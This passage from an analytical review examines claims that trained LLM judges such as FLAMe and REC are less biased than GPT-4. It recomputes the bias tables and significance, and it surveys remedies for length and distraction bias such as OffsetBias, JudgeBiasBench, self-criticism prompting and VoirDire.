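Google made FLAMe by training PaLM-2-24B, one of its own language models, on 5.3 million human judgments from earlier research. These covered 102 tasks, such as comparing chatbot answers, checking summaries against their sources and finding bugs in code. Vu and colleagues argue that a collection this large and varied lets a judge learn general patterns of human judgment without the biases of commercial models. Two variants, FLAMe-RM and FLAMe-Opt-RM, were trained more specifically for the tasks of a reward model.

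Vu and colleagues report length bias as the distance from 50%, so zero is the best score for every bias in the table.

| Bias | Random choice | Llama-2-70B | GPT-4 | FLAMe-24B | FLAMe-RM-24B | FLAMe-Opt-RM-24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Model names | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Length | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
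| Self-preference | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Claimed majority | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Distraction | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Without model names and self-preference, FLAMe-24B and GPT-4 have the same average:

$$\frac{0.08+0.03+0.18+0.00}{4} = \frac{0.23+0.06+0.00+0.00}{4} = 0.0725.$$

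FLAMe does better than GPT-4 on position and length, but worse on claimed majorities by as much as those two gains combined. It followed the false majority twice in 18% of pairs, while GPT-4 practically never did. Vu and colleagues write that FLAMe is significantly better than GPT-4 or on a par with it in all six categories, but their table contradicts this.

It is unclear what FLAMe's self-preference score of 0.38 measures, because FLAMe wrote none of the answers it judged. Google used CoBBLEr's original answers, which came from models such as GPT-4, Vicuna and Falcon. Vu and colleagues say elsewhere in their paper that FLAMe avoids self-preference because it doesn't judge its own answers. One could test such a judge by adding "(You)" to the label of one answer, but they say they report the version of the test with anonymous labels, and CoBBLEr's prompt for that version doesn't include "(You)".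 They don't explain what they counted as self-preference.

GPT-4 was probably the strongest of the models that wrote the answers, so a fair judge would also have picked its answers often. Its score of 0.78 is therefore not necessarily a sign of bias. Koo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also report a version with real model names, in which GPT-4 picked its own answers 6% of the time. If Google had used that version, GPT-4's average would have been 0.19 instead of 0.31. FLAMe's score in that version is unknown.

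The model-name score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the same slot in both orders while it could see the models' names. It accounts for almost two thirds of the total gap between FLAMe and GPT-4. Koo and colleagues compare it with the position score, since a judge that ignores names should score the same on both. GPT-4's score rose from 0.23 without names to 0.79 with them, while FLAMe's rose only from 0.08 to 0.09. Google averaged the two scores, which counts position bias twice, but FLAMe still has a large lead if we subtract the position score from the model-name score.

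However, the score does not detect the most obvious kind of name bias, which is always picking the more famous model. The names move with the answers, so a judge with this bias gives consistent verdicts and scores 0.00. FLAMe's 0.09 shows that seeing names hardly affected its consistency, but the names could still have changed which answers it preferred. Testing for that requires comparing its verdicts on the same pair with and without names.

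GPT-4's 0.79 is also odd. It means GPT-4 picked the same slot twice in 79% of pairs, whereas a coin flip would do so in 50%. GPT-4 picked the first slot twice in 46% of pairs and the last slot twice in 33%, so it had no strong overall preference for either slot, yet it usually stuck to one of them on any given pair. This should have been a reason to rerun the test before relying on the figure.

FLAMe scores much lower than GPT-4 on position bias (0.08 against 0.23), but randomness may explain part of the gap, because Koo and colleagues ran their judges at a temperature of 1.0. A judge that chooses at random on 10% of pairs will pick the same slot twice on about 5% of pairs, even if it has no position bias. GPT-4 picked the first slot twice on 17% of pairs and the last slot twice on 6%. Noise would affect both slots equally, so up to 12 of GPT-4's 23 points could be noise and only 11 a real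 preference for the first slot. Google added FLAMe's two figures together, so the same check can't be done there.

### Copied scores and missing verdicts

Vu and colleagues took GPT-4's scores from Koo and colleagues, but ran FLAMe themselves after converting the prompts to FLAMe's format. The two judges were therefore given the same answers in different prompts, and probably run at different temperatures, since Vu and colleagues used a temperature of 0 in their main experiments. In those experiments, they gave newer versions of GPT-4 the same instructions as FLAMe, which they said was to make the comparison fair, and they could have done the same in the bias test.

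Small changes to a prompt can change a bias score by more than the reported difference in length bias. When Koo and colleagues replaced the claimed majority of 85% with a random figure between 50% and 85%, GPT-4's score rose from 0.00 to 0.06, which is twice FLAMe's lead on length. Vu and colleagues illustrate the distraction test with the sentence "Response A is about cats", which describes the answer, whereas a remark about apples and oranges does not. If FLAMe was tested with sentences like this, the test was different, because a statement that an answer about basil is really about cats could be a reason to reject it.

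The table also lacks the original PaLM-2-24B, although Vu and colleagues include it in their tests of accuracy. So even if FLAMe is less biased than GPT-4, we can't tell whether this comes from training on human judgments or PaLM-2 was already less biased. In CoBBLEr, people followed the claimed majority and the irrelevant sentences more often than FLAMe did, so copying human judgments doesn't obviously remove these biases.

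The average is a poor summary. A coin flip scores 0.30, slightly better than GPT-4. Llama-2-70B scores 0.19, better than any judge in Google's table except FLAMe, but its valid response rate averaged only 54% and was 17% on the position test.

The original LLaMA-65B, which Google's table leaves out, is an even clearer example. Its CoBBLEr scores, combined in Google's way, are 0.61 for position, 0.08 for length, 0.01 for distraction and 0.00 for the other three, for an average of 0.12, slightly lower than FLAMe's. But LLaMA-65B's valid response rate averaged 14%, and was 3% in the test with the claimed majority. Koo and colleagues warn that models with so few valid verdicts have abnormal scores and are not strong enough to use as judges. Google's bias analysis doesn't give valid response rates for any judge, including FLAMe.

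### How certain the length result is

CoBBLEr contains thousands of pairs but only 50 questions. This makes the difference in length bias much less certain than it seems.

If all 5,250 pairs were independent, each judge's share for the longer answer would have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. For the difference between two judges, it would be

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{5250} + \frac{0.25}{5250}} \approx 0.98 \text{ points}.$$

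FLAMe's lead of 3 points would then be about three standard errors, which is strong evidence that the difference isn't chance.

But the pairs are not independent, because each question has only 15 answers and each answer appears in 14 pairs. If the best answer to a question is also the longest, it may win all 14 of its comparisons and add 14 verdicts for the longer answer. On another question, the best answer may be the shortest and have the opposite effect.

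Suppose that verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.05. This value is an assumption, since neither paper reports the actual one. With 105 pairs per question, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (105 - 1) \times 0.05 = 6.2.$$

The standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{6.2} \approx 2.5$, to about 2.4 points, so FLAMe's lead is then only about 1.2 standard errors. Chance could easily produce a difference that large. Even a correlation of 0.014 would make the lead non-significant at the usual 5% level.

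Both judges evaluated the same pairs, so a paired analysis might be somewhat more precise, but it would require their verdicts on individual pairs. Vu and colleagues call the overall difference significant but report no significance test.

Google reports distances from 50%, which also doesn't show whether FLAMe prefers long or short answers. A score of 0.03 could mean that it picks the longer answer 53% of the time or 47%. People picked the longer answer 52% of the time on a sample of the pairs. GPT-4 picked it 56% of the time, so FLAMe is closer to people than GPT-4 is if its share is 53%, but slightly further away if its share is 47%.

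### GPT-4 in the December 2024 rerun

The rerun by Sumita and colleagues used the same 50 questions, with answers from 16 models. It gives a second set of scores for GPT-4:

| Bias | GPT-4, Koo and colleagues | GPT-4, Sumita and colleagues | FLAMe-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Model names | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Length | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Self-preference | 0.78 | 0.03 (different test) | 0.38 |
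| Claimed majority | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Distraction | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

GPT-4 now scores about the same as FLAMe on length bias. The difference between the two GPT-4 runs is as large as the difference Google reported between GPT-4 and FLAMe.

The high score for model names also disappeared. GPT-4 picked the same slot twice slightly less often with names than without them. For claimed majorities, the change was unfavorable to GPT-4, which did slightly worse than FLAMe instead of much better.

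The new average of 0.09 would make GPT-4 less biased than FLAMe, but this depends on the self-preference score. Sumita and colleagues added "(You)" to the label of each answer in turn and counted how often the judge chose that answer, regardless of who had written it. This is a better test of self-preference, but its result isn't comparable with FLAMe's 0.38. Without the self-preference scores, FLAMe has the lower average, at 0.08 against GPT-4's 0.11.

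The rerun also shows how missing verdicts can affect a distraction score. GPT-3.5 scored 0.001, but only 71% of its responses had the required format. When the researchers also accepted responses that named a winner in another format, its valid response rate rose to 100% and its score to 0.004. The effect was tiny, but the researchers had to check the missing responses to know that.

### The claim for REC

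Hsu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), at Salesforce and the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar claim for their judges in *Rate, Explain and Cite (REC)*. They trained three models to rate texts, explain the ratings and cite evidence. They report that the largest, REC-70B, which is based on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, has the lowest average bias on CoBBLEr of all the judges they tested, 0.2141 against 0.2279 for GPT-4 Turbo.

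| Bias | REC-70B | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.073 | 0.092 | 0.115 |
| Claimed majority | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.251 |
| Model names | 0.258 | 0.399 | 0.318 |
| "Selective" | 0.487 | 0.431 | 0.545 |
| Length | 0.572 | 0.569 | 0.599 |
| Distraction | 0.0091 | 0.0015 | 0.0116 |
| "Frequency" | 0.0043 | 0.0046 | 0.0705 |
| Average | 0.2141 | 0.2279 | 0.2729 |

REC-70B has a better average than GPT-4 Turbo but does slightly worse on both length and distraction. It picked the longer answer 57.2% of the time, against 56.9% for GPT-4 Turbo. Its distraction score of 0.0091 corresponds to roughly 50 pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo's 0.0015 to fewer than 10. These differences are too small to establish that REC-70B is more biased on length or easier to distract, but they don't support the claim that it is less biased on length or harder to distract.

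REC's lead, like FLAMe's, depends on the score for model names. Without that score, GPT-4 Turbo has the lower average, 0.199 against 0.207. It is also unclear what the average represents, because CoBBLEr has no biases called "selective" or "frequency", and Hsu and colleagues don't define them where they report the results.

The length score is also the raw share of cases in which the judge picks the longer answer, with lower scores counted as better, so a judge that always picked the shorter answer would get a perfect 0. Using the distance from 50% instead gives REC-70B 0.072 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.069, which lowers both averages without changing the gap between them.

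The comparison with Llama-3.1-70B is more informative, because REC-70B is a trained version of that model and went through the same test. The training reduced the score for claimed majorities from 0.251 to 0.095 and improved every other score too. But the length score improved by only 2.7 points, which could be chance with 50 questions, and Llama-3.1-70B already scored close to zero on distraction.

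### The best case for the developers

FLAMe's strongest result is on position bias. It beats GPT-4's original score by 15 points, which is almost nine standard errors even with the assumed correlation of 0.05 between verdicts on the same question. It also beats GPT-4's better score in the rerun by about 7 points, or more than four standard errors. Differences in prompts and temperature could account for some of this lead, but FLAMe appears to be very consistent when the answers swap places.

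FLAMe's low bias scores also don't come from an inability to judge. In Google's tests, FLAMe-24B did about as well as a January 2024 version of GPT-4, scoring 86.0% to GPT-4's 85.9% on RewardBench and 81.1% to 80.6% on a test of whether documents support a claim. Length can give away many RewardBench answers, but the second test asks about one claim at a time, so a judge can't choose by comparing lengths. This GPT-4 is newer than the one in the bias table, and Google never measured both the accuracy and the bias of any single version of GPT-4.

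The three FLAMe variants also scored within 0.03 of each other on length and claimed majorities and identically on distraction, so the results don't depend on one lucky training run. Google could reasonably have claimed that FLAMe was more consistent than GPT-4 when the order of the answers changed, and that the test found no sign that FLAMe was worse on length or distraction. For REC-70B, the best-supported claim is that training made it less biased than the Llama model it started from, mainly because it follows claimed majorities less often.

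Newer models have since replaced the ones in these comparisons. Koo and colleagues warned that their results could soon be outdated, and noted that OpenAI no longer offered InstructGPT, one of their judges. By July 2026, *Chain-of-Models* (2026) counted GPT-4o among the older models in its tests of several biases. With distracting information in the prompt, Kimi-K2.5, a recent model, answered 97.0% of factual questions correctly, but no model reached 91% under all four kinds of cue. Lukassen and colleagues' October 2026 retest covers current commercial judges such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but not FLAMe or REC. A lower score than GPT-4's on CoBBLEr therefore doesn't show whether FLAMe or REC is less biased than current commercial models.

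## Judges trained or instructed to ignore length and distraction

Developers have tried to reduce bias in judges by changing the training examples, the prompts, or the method for combining several judges' scores. Most of these remedies worked on the tests their developers chose, but those tests rarely isolate length and hardly ever include an irrelevant remark.

| Remedy | Compared with | Commercial judges on the same test | Separate length result | Separate result for an irrelevant remark |
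|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attractive wrong answers (OffsetBias) | The same model, trained on the same human choices without those answers | GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 | Yes | No |
| Training on wrong answers with a known cue (JudgeBiasBench) | The same model and training method without those answers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini, GPT-3.5 | No | No |
| Warning the judge, or having it criticise its verdict | The same judge with an ordinary prompt, and a trained bias detector | Claude Opus 4.6, one of the treated judges | Yes | No |
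| Calibrating a panel of judges (VoirDire) | Other ways of combining the same judges' scores | None | No | No |

### Attractive wrong answers

The NCSOFT reward model that Reber and colleagues examined came from a project that Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) describe in *OffsetBias*. They assumed that judges pick up biases from training data in which GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred answers, which tend to be long. To counter this, they added training pairs in which the more attractive answer is wrong.

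They made these pairs in two ways. In the first, GPT-4 altered a question slightly and answered the altered version, while a weaker source answered the original. GPT-4's answer was more polished but off topic. In the second, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate fault, such as a false fact or irrelevant material. They then dropped the pairs that two existing judges both got right and added the remaining 8,504 to 268,000 human judgments.

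Their length test has 17 handmade pairs, each shown in both orders, for a total of 34 verdicts. Llama 3 8B chose the right answer 23.5% of the time before training, 76.5% after training on the human judgments alone, and 85.3% with the new pairs added. GPT-4o scored 91.2%. Adding the new pairs produced only 3 more correct verdicts than training on the human judgments alone. The full gain over the untrained model was 21 verdicts, so comparing only those two models would overstate the effect of the new pairs.

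With the new pairs, the judge's agreement with human votes on ordinary answers, measured on MT-Bench, rose from 73.7% to 77.9%. GPT-4o's agreement was 80.8%.

The results for the reward model are more mixed, and the researchers compared it only with the untreated original. Its accuracy rose from 41.2% to 82.4% on the length test, and its RewardBench average rose from 85.8% to 89.8%. But when the wrong answer contained more familiar knowledge, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 58.3%. Park and colleagues warn that a collection of counterexamples introduces the opposite bias, which may have happened to the later reward models that preferred short wrong answers.

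### What JudgeBiasBench measures

JudgeBiasBench, which *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* introduced in March 2026, tests twelve biases. Its measure, the bias sensitivity rate, covers only verdicts that were right before the edit:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{verdicts right before the edit and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts right before the edit}}.$$

In the length test, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites the worse answer to be wordier and the better one to be less wordy. Another test inserts the phrase "wait, wait, wait" between the answers, with the worse answer second. No test adds a stray remark about an assistant, but this one comes closest. The table gives the rates as percentages.

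| Judge | Length | Inserted phrase | All biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Commercial* | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 11.9 | 10.2 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 13.5 | 35.2 |
| *Open, prompted* | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 11.4 | 11.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 8.7 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 7.1 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.2 | 33.7 | 26.9 |
| *Trained as judges* | | | |
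| Selene-1-Mini 8B | 23.9 | 15.6 | 23.9 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 51.2 | 15.2 | 42.4 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 59.1 | 9.7 | 31.6 |
| Auto-J-13B | 73.8 | 19.2 | 38.5 |
| *Reward models (nine biases)* | | | |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 12.5 | – | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2 | 30.8 | – | 25.0 |

Unlike the excess, this rate includes changes that come from inconsistency. Over all twelve tests, the edits turned 384 of Claude's right verdicts wrong and 291 of its wrong verdicts right, so its accuracy fell by only 2 points. GPT-3.5 had 1,087 changes for the worse and 118 for the better, so its accuracy fell by more than 21 points. The difference between the two judges is real, but much of Claude's 10.2% is probably not an effect of the cues.

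The length test, like CALM's, adds words only to the worse answer, so it can't detect a bias against long answers. Skywork's low rate may partly reflect that bias, since Fein and colleagues found that reward models from the same family penalised padding.

A filter also limits the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each rewritten pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs where its choice matched the original human choice. Of 500 length pairs, 291 remained. The filter removes pairs in which the rewriting changed which answer was better, but it also removes any pair in which the added length led Gemini to choose the wrong answer. The remaining pairs tend to be easy. Before any edit, Claude was right on 79% to 95% of the pairs in the nine filtered tests and on 74% to 80% in the three unfiltered ones.

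JudgeBiasBench therefore shows how often length overturns a preference that is clear to a strong judge. It probably understates the effect on close pairs.

### Training on known cues

The same researchers trained judges to resist the twelve biases. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote additional wrong answers that displayed the cue prominently. GPT-4o then checked whether the original better answer was still better, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% of cases that failed.

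Judges that write out their verdicts were trained in two stages. They first learned to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples per bias. They were then trained with reinforcement learning, writing four verdicts for each prompt. A correct verdict earned one point and a badly formatted one lost half a point, and the training made verdicts that scored above the average of the four more likely.

For reward models, the researchers used a contrastive loss:

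$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + e^{s^-/\tau} + \sum_i e^{\tilde{s}_i/\tau}}.$$

Here $s^+$ is the score of the better answer, $s^-$ that of the ordinary worse answer, and $\tilde{s}_i$ the scores of the wrong answers with cues. The constant $\tau$ is 0.5. If the better answer scores 2, the ordinary worse one 1 and a wordy wrong one 2, the loss is 0.76. Lowering the wordy answer's score to 1 reduces the loss to 0.24, so training pushes that score down.

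The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B as percentages. The hinge loss is a standard alternative that compares two answers at a time. On JudgeBench, a judge that writes its verdicts had to pick the right answer in both orders of presentation, which makes its scores lower than those of reward models.

| Training | BSR | Accuracy before edits | Accuracy after edits | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
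| *Written verdicts* | | | | |
| None | 26.9 | 71.8 | 61.4 | 37.1 |
| Two stages, no cue data | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 53.4 |
| OffsetBias data, imitation only | 20.5 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 51.4 |
| Two stages, cue data | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 49.7 |
| *Reward models* | | | | |
| Hinge loss, no cue data | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 | 60.9 |
| Hinge loss, OffsetBias data | 29.6 | 77.4 | 60.9 | 61.4 |
| Hinge loss, cue data | 14.4 | 75.9 | 77.7 | 63.1 |
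| Contrastive loss, no cue data | 30.4 | 74.3 | 58.4 | 62.3 |
| Contrastive loss, cue data | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 58.3 |

Most of the reduction came from the cue data, which lowered the rate by 19 points with the hinge loss. Switching to the contrastive loss lowered it by only 2 more. The fairest comparison with OffsetBias is also between reward models trained with the hinge loss, where the rate was 14.4% with the new data and 29.6% with OffsetBias's data. The new data still had an advantage, because the researchers designed them for the same biases as the test.

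Training on cue data slightly reduced accuracy. The judge with written verdicts scored 3.7 points lower on JudgeBench, and between 0.7 and 2.5 points lower on three other general tests, than it did after the same two-stage training without cue data. Adding more cue data reduced accuracy further. With as many cue pairs as ordinary ones, the judge scored 53.2% on RMB, one of those tests, compared with 61.6% without any cue pairs.

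The treated 7B judge's rate of 10.8% is close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 10.2%, but Claude is about 12 points more accurate on the unedited pairs. The treated judge had also trained on the biases in the test. Without separate post-training figures for length and the inserted phrase, the average doesn't show that the treated judge matches Claude on either.

In the table, the treated judges were also 2 to 5 points more accurate after the edits than before. A judge that ignores a cue should do about equally well with and without it. The filter may explain part of the rise, since it selects edited pairs with a clear winner, but Claude's accuracy fell slightly on the same test. The treated judges may have learned that an answer with a prominent cue is usually wrong, which was true in their training data. To check this for length, the researchers would have to pad the better answer.

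### Warnings and self-criticism

Changing a judge's prompt takes fewer resources than training the judge. In October 2026, Yin, Wu and colleagues tested two prompting methods in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. In the first, the prompt warns the judge about a specific bias before it compares the answers. In the second, the judge gives its verdict, examines whether the bias influenced that verdict, and then decides again.

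They compared both methods with an ordinary prompt and with RBD-8B, a model that other researchers had trained to detect four biases, including length bias. The length test used 500 school maths problems. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Trained detector | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 97.8% | 98.6% |
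| gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% | 94.4% | 97.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 89.4% | 91.6% |

The warning had almost no effect on length bias. Self-criticism helped Gemma a lot and Claude somewhat, but for gpt-oss it corrected a net 4 verdicts out of 500, which could be chance. Gemma with self-criticism still did slightly worse than Claude with an ordinary prompt.

Self-criticism also works better against length bias when the prompt names the biases to check for. When the researchers asked Claude only whether "any systematic bias" had affected its verdict, its accuracy on the length test was 94.8%, barely above the ordinary prompt. Listing all seven biases in the study raised accuracy to 97.8%. Yin and colleagues conclude that general self-criticism is nearly as effective as criticism aimed at one bias, but for length this is true only if the prompt lists the possible biases.

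These results don't show how the methods perform when the longer answer is right. Lukassen and colleagues found that current commercial judges penalize padding. A warning about length could increase that penalty, so a developer should test a new prompt by padding each answer in turn.

### Calibrating a panel

Combining several judges reduces random error, but it doesn't help if they all like long answers. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, try to measure such shared tastes and remove them from the combined score. Their method, published in November 2026, works as follows:

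1. Take some inputs and change only a surface feature, for instance by making a text shorter or wordier or by adding formatting.
2. Have every judge score both versions, and record the changes in score as a vector $\Delta$ with one entry per judge.
3. Average the products $\Delta\Delta^\top$ into a matrix $G$, which shows which judges react to the edits and which react together.
4. Reduce the part of each new score vector $x$ that lies in the most sensitive directions:

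$$\tilde{x} = x - \alpha\,\frac{Gx}{\lambda_{\max}(G)}.$$

5. Give more weight to judges whose scores vary between items but change little under the edits.

In step 4, $\lambda_{\max}(G)$ is the largest eigenvalue of $G$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction from 0 to 1. If padding raises judge 1's score by one point and leaves judge 2's unchanged, the correction with $\alpha = 1$ removes judge 1's scores entirely and keeps judge 2's. If padding raises both scores by one point, the corrected scores are $(x_1 - x_2)/2$ and $(x_2 - x_1)/2$, so the correction removes everything the judges agreed on, including their agreement about quality. The method therefore needs judges whose scores change differently in response to the edits.

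Shin and Sala tested VoirDire on panels of 11 or 20 small open models acting as judges. It beat the best existing way of combining the judges' scores on 11 of 12 datasets. On Chatbot Arena votes, for example, accuracy rose from 59.6% to 64.6%. All methods used the same judges and items, but VoirDire also chose its edits from 12 to 53 candidates per dataset by checking which ones improved results on labelled examples. Some of its lead may come from that search.

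The evidence on bias is more limited. Adding rich formatting moved the combined score by 0.304 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.418 for the best alternative, and adding references moved it by 0.234, compared with 0.286. Some of these edits also made the answers longer, but there was no separate test of length or of irrelevant remarks, and no comparison of the panels with a commercial judge.

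### Trained judges on other tasks

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that a trained judge may do well only on tasks like those in its training data. They compared GPT-4 with four trained judges: JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus. On Prometheus's own test set, its scores correlated at 0.86 with the reference scores, and GPT-4's at 0.74. But Prometheus did badly on the other judges' pairwise test sets, and three judges trained on other data reached correlations of only 0.40 to 0.61 on Prometheus's test.

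They also used LLMBar, a test set in which many wrong answers look better than the right ones. GPT-4 was right 64% to 77% of the time on its four adversarial parts, while the trained judges were right only 17% to 47% of the time, which is worse than guessing. LLMBar mixes length with fluency and other surface features, so these results don't measure length bias alone.

Huang and colleagues conclude that training had turned the judges into classifiers for one task. They trained a text classifier about 20 times smaller than JudgeLM on the same data, and it scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, compared with JudgeLM's 82.4%. They also found that asking Auto-J and Prometheus to assess one specific aspect, such as toxicity, hardly changed their performance. Telling such a judge to ignore length may therefore have no effect.

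However, the poor results on LLMBar may have more to do with weak models than with training. In Park and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5, which had no specific training as a judge, averaged only 31% on the adversarial parts. Llama 3 8B averaged 45% without judge training, 64% after training on human judgments and 76% with the OffsetBias pairs, close to GPT-4o's 79%. Training can therefore make a judge less likely to choose attractive wrong answers.

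Developers of trained judges also report good results outside their training data:

- *JudgeLM* (2023) reports that the judge works on ToxicChat, a benchmark unlike its training data.
- *CompassJudger-1* (2024) agrees that many trained judges can no longer follow unfamiliar prompts, but reports that its own reaches over 95% of GPT-4o's judging ability on one benchmark.
- *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) describes a 32B judge that does about as well on general exams as the standard chat version of the same model.
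- *Flex-Judge* (2025) reports length preferences closer to those of human raters than GPT-4V's and Gemini's. The results for the two commercial models come from an earlier paper.

Only the last of these concerns length, and like Google's claim for FLAMe, it relies on figures taken from other work. The others show that a trained judge can keep its general abilities, but not that it can resist a misleading cue.

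More recent work suggests that the original worry still applies. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that nearly all the trained judges it tested did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions they had seen in training. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), judges had to find the step where an AI agent's work went wrong, and a boundary in the records revealed the answer. Four trained judges scored at least 99.7%, 41 points above GPT-4.1. When the researchers added text that continued the task past the boundary, the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 points. Before training, Qwen3-8B lost only 4.5 points from the same change. A trained judge can therefore beat a commercial one by a wide margin just by learning a quirk of the test.

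### New cues and natural answers

The gains from training a judge on OffsetBias transferred unevenly to new tests. One part of LLMBar creates its wrong answers with the same off-topic method as the OffsetBias training pairs. On that part, training on the pairs raised the judge's accuracy from 73.4% to 91.8%, above GPT-4o's 86.4%. On another part, which creates its wrong answers with a different method, accuracy rose only from 59.6% to 60.6%, while GPT-4o scored 74.5%.

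The trained detector in Yin and colleagues' study had a similar problem with three biases it had not seen in training, making the judges less accurate in 5 of 9 cases. Self-criticism improved accuracy in all 9, but the prompt named the bias each time, so the judge didn't have to identify it.

VoirDire transferred better between related cues. After calibration on other kinds of formatting, such as numbered lists, it kept 72% to 81% of the improvement from calibrating on the test's own formatting edits. Calibration on formatting also gave 91% to 103% of the full improvement for added references. Nobody has tested whether this extends to padding or stray remarks.

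*Making Bias Non-Predictive* provides the most direct evidence on distraction. It used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on exam questions that included a claim about what most people choose. The claim was right half the time, so neither following nor opposing it was a useful strategy. The paper then tested the model with irrelevant remarks, which it had not seen in training. The table shows the model's accuracy on 246 two-option questions.

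| Version of Qwen3-4B | No cue | Remark favours the right option | Remark favours the wrong option | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 66.2% | 78.8% | 45.9% | 32.9 |
| Prompt against bias | 40.9% | 69.9% | 32.1% | 37.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.4% | 71.5% | 75.2% | −3.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.8% | 81.7% | 73.9% | 7.8 |

Reinforcement learning on false majorities made the model much harder to distract. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of cue did too, although the researchers argue that it generalises poorly. Reinforcement learning did not help with every new cue. When the prompt cited research in favour of one option, the gap in accuracy between citations supporting the right option and those supporting the wrong one grew from 9 to 15 points after training. The prompt against bias made this small model perform worse even without a cue, so the benefits Yin and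 colleagues found with larger models may not carry over to small ones.

This is also the only one of these studies that compares training and prompting on the same model. However, the model had to solve questions with one right answer rather than compare two chatbot answers.

Most of the evidence from natural answers is about accuracy rather than length bias. The OffsetBias judge agreed with people more often on MT-Bench, but it could have done so without becoming less sensitive to length. The exception is a test of the OffsetBias reward model by Reber and colleagues, who started from natural answers and still found some reduction in length bias.
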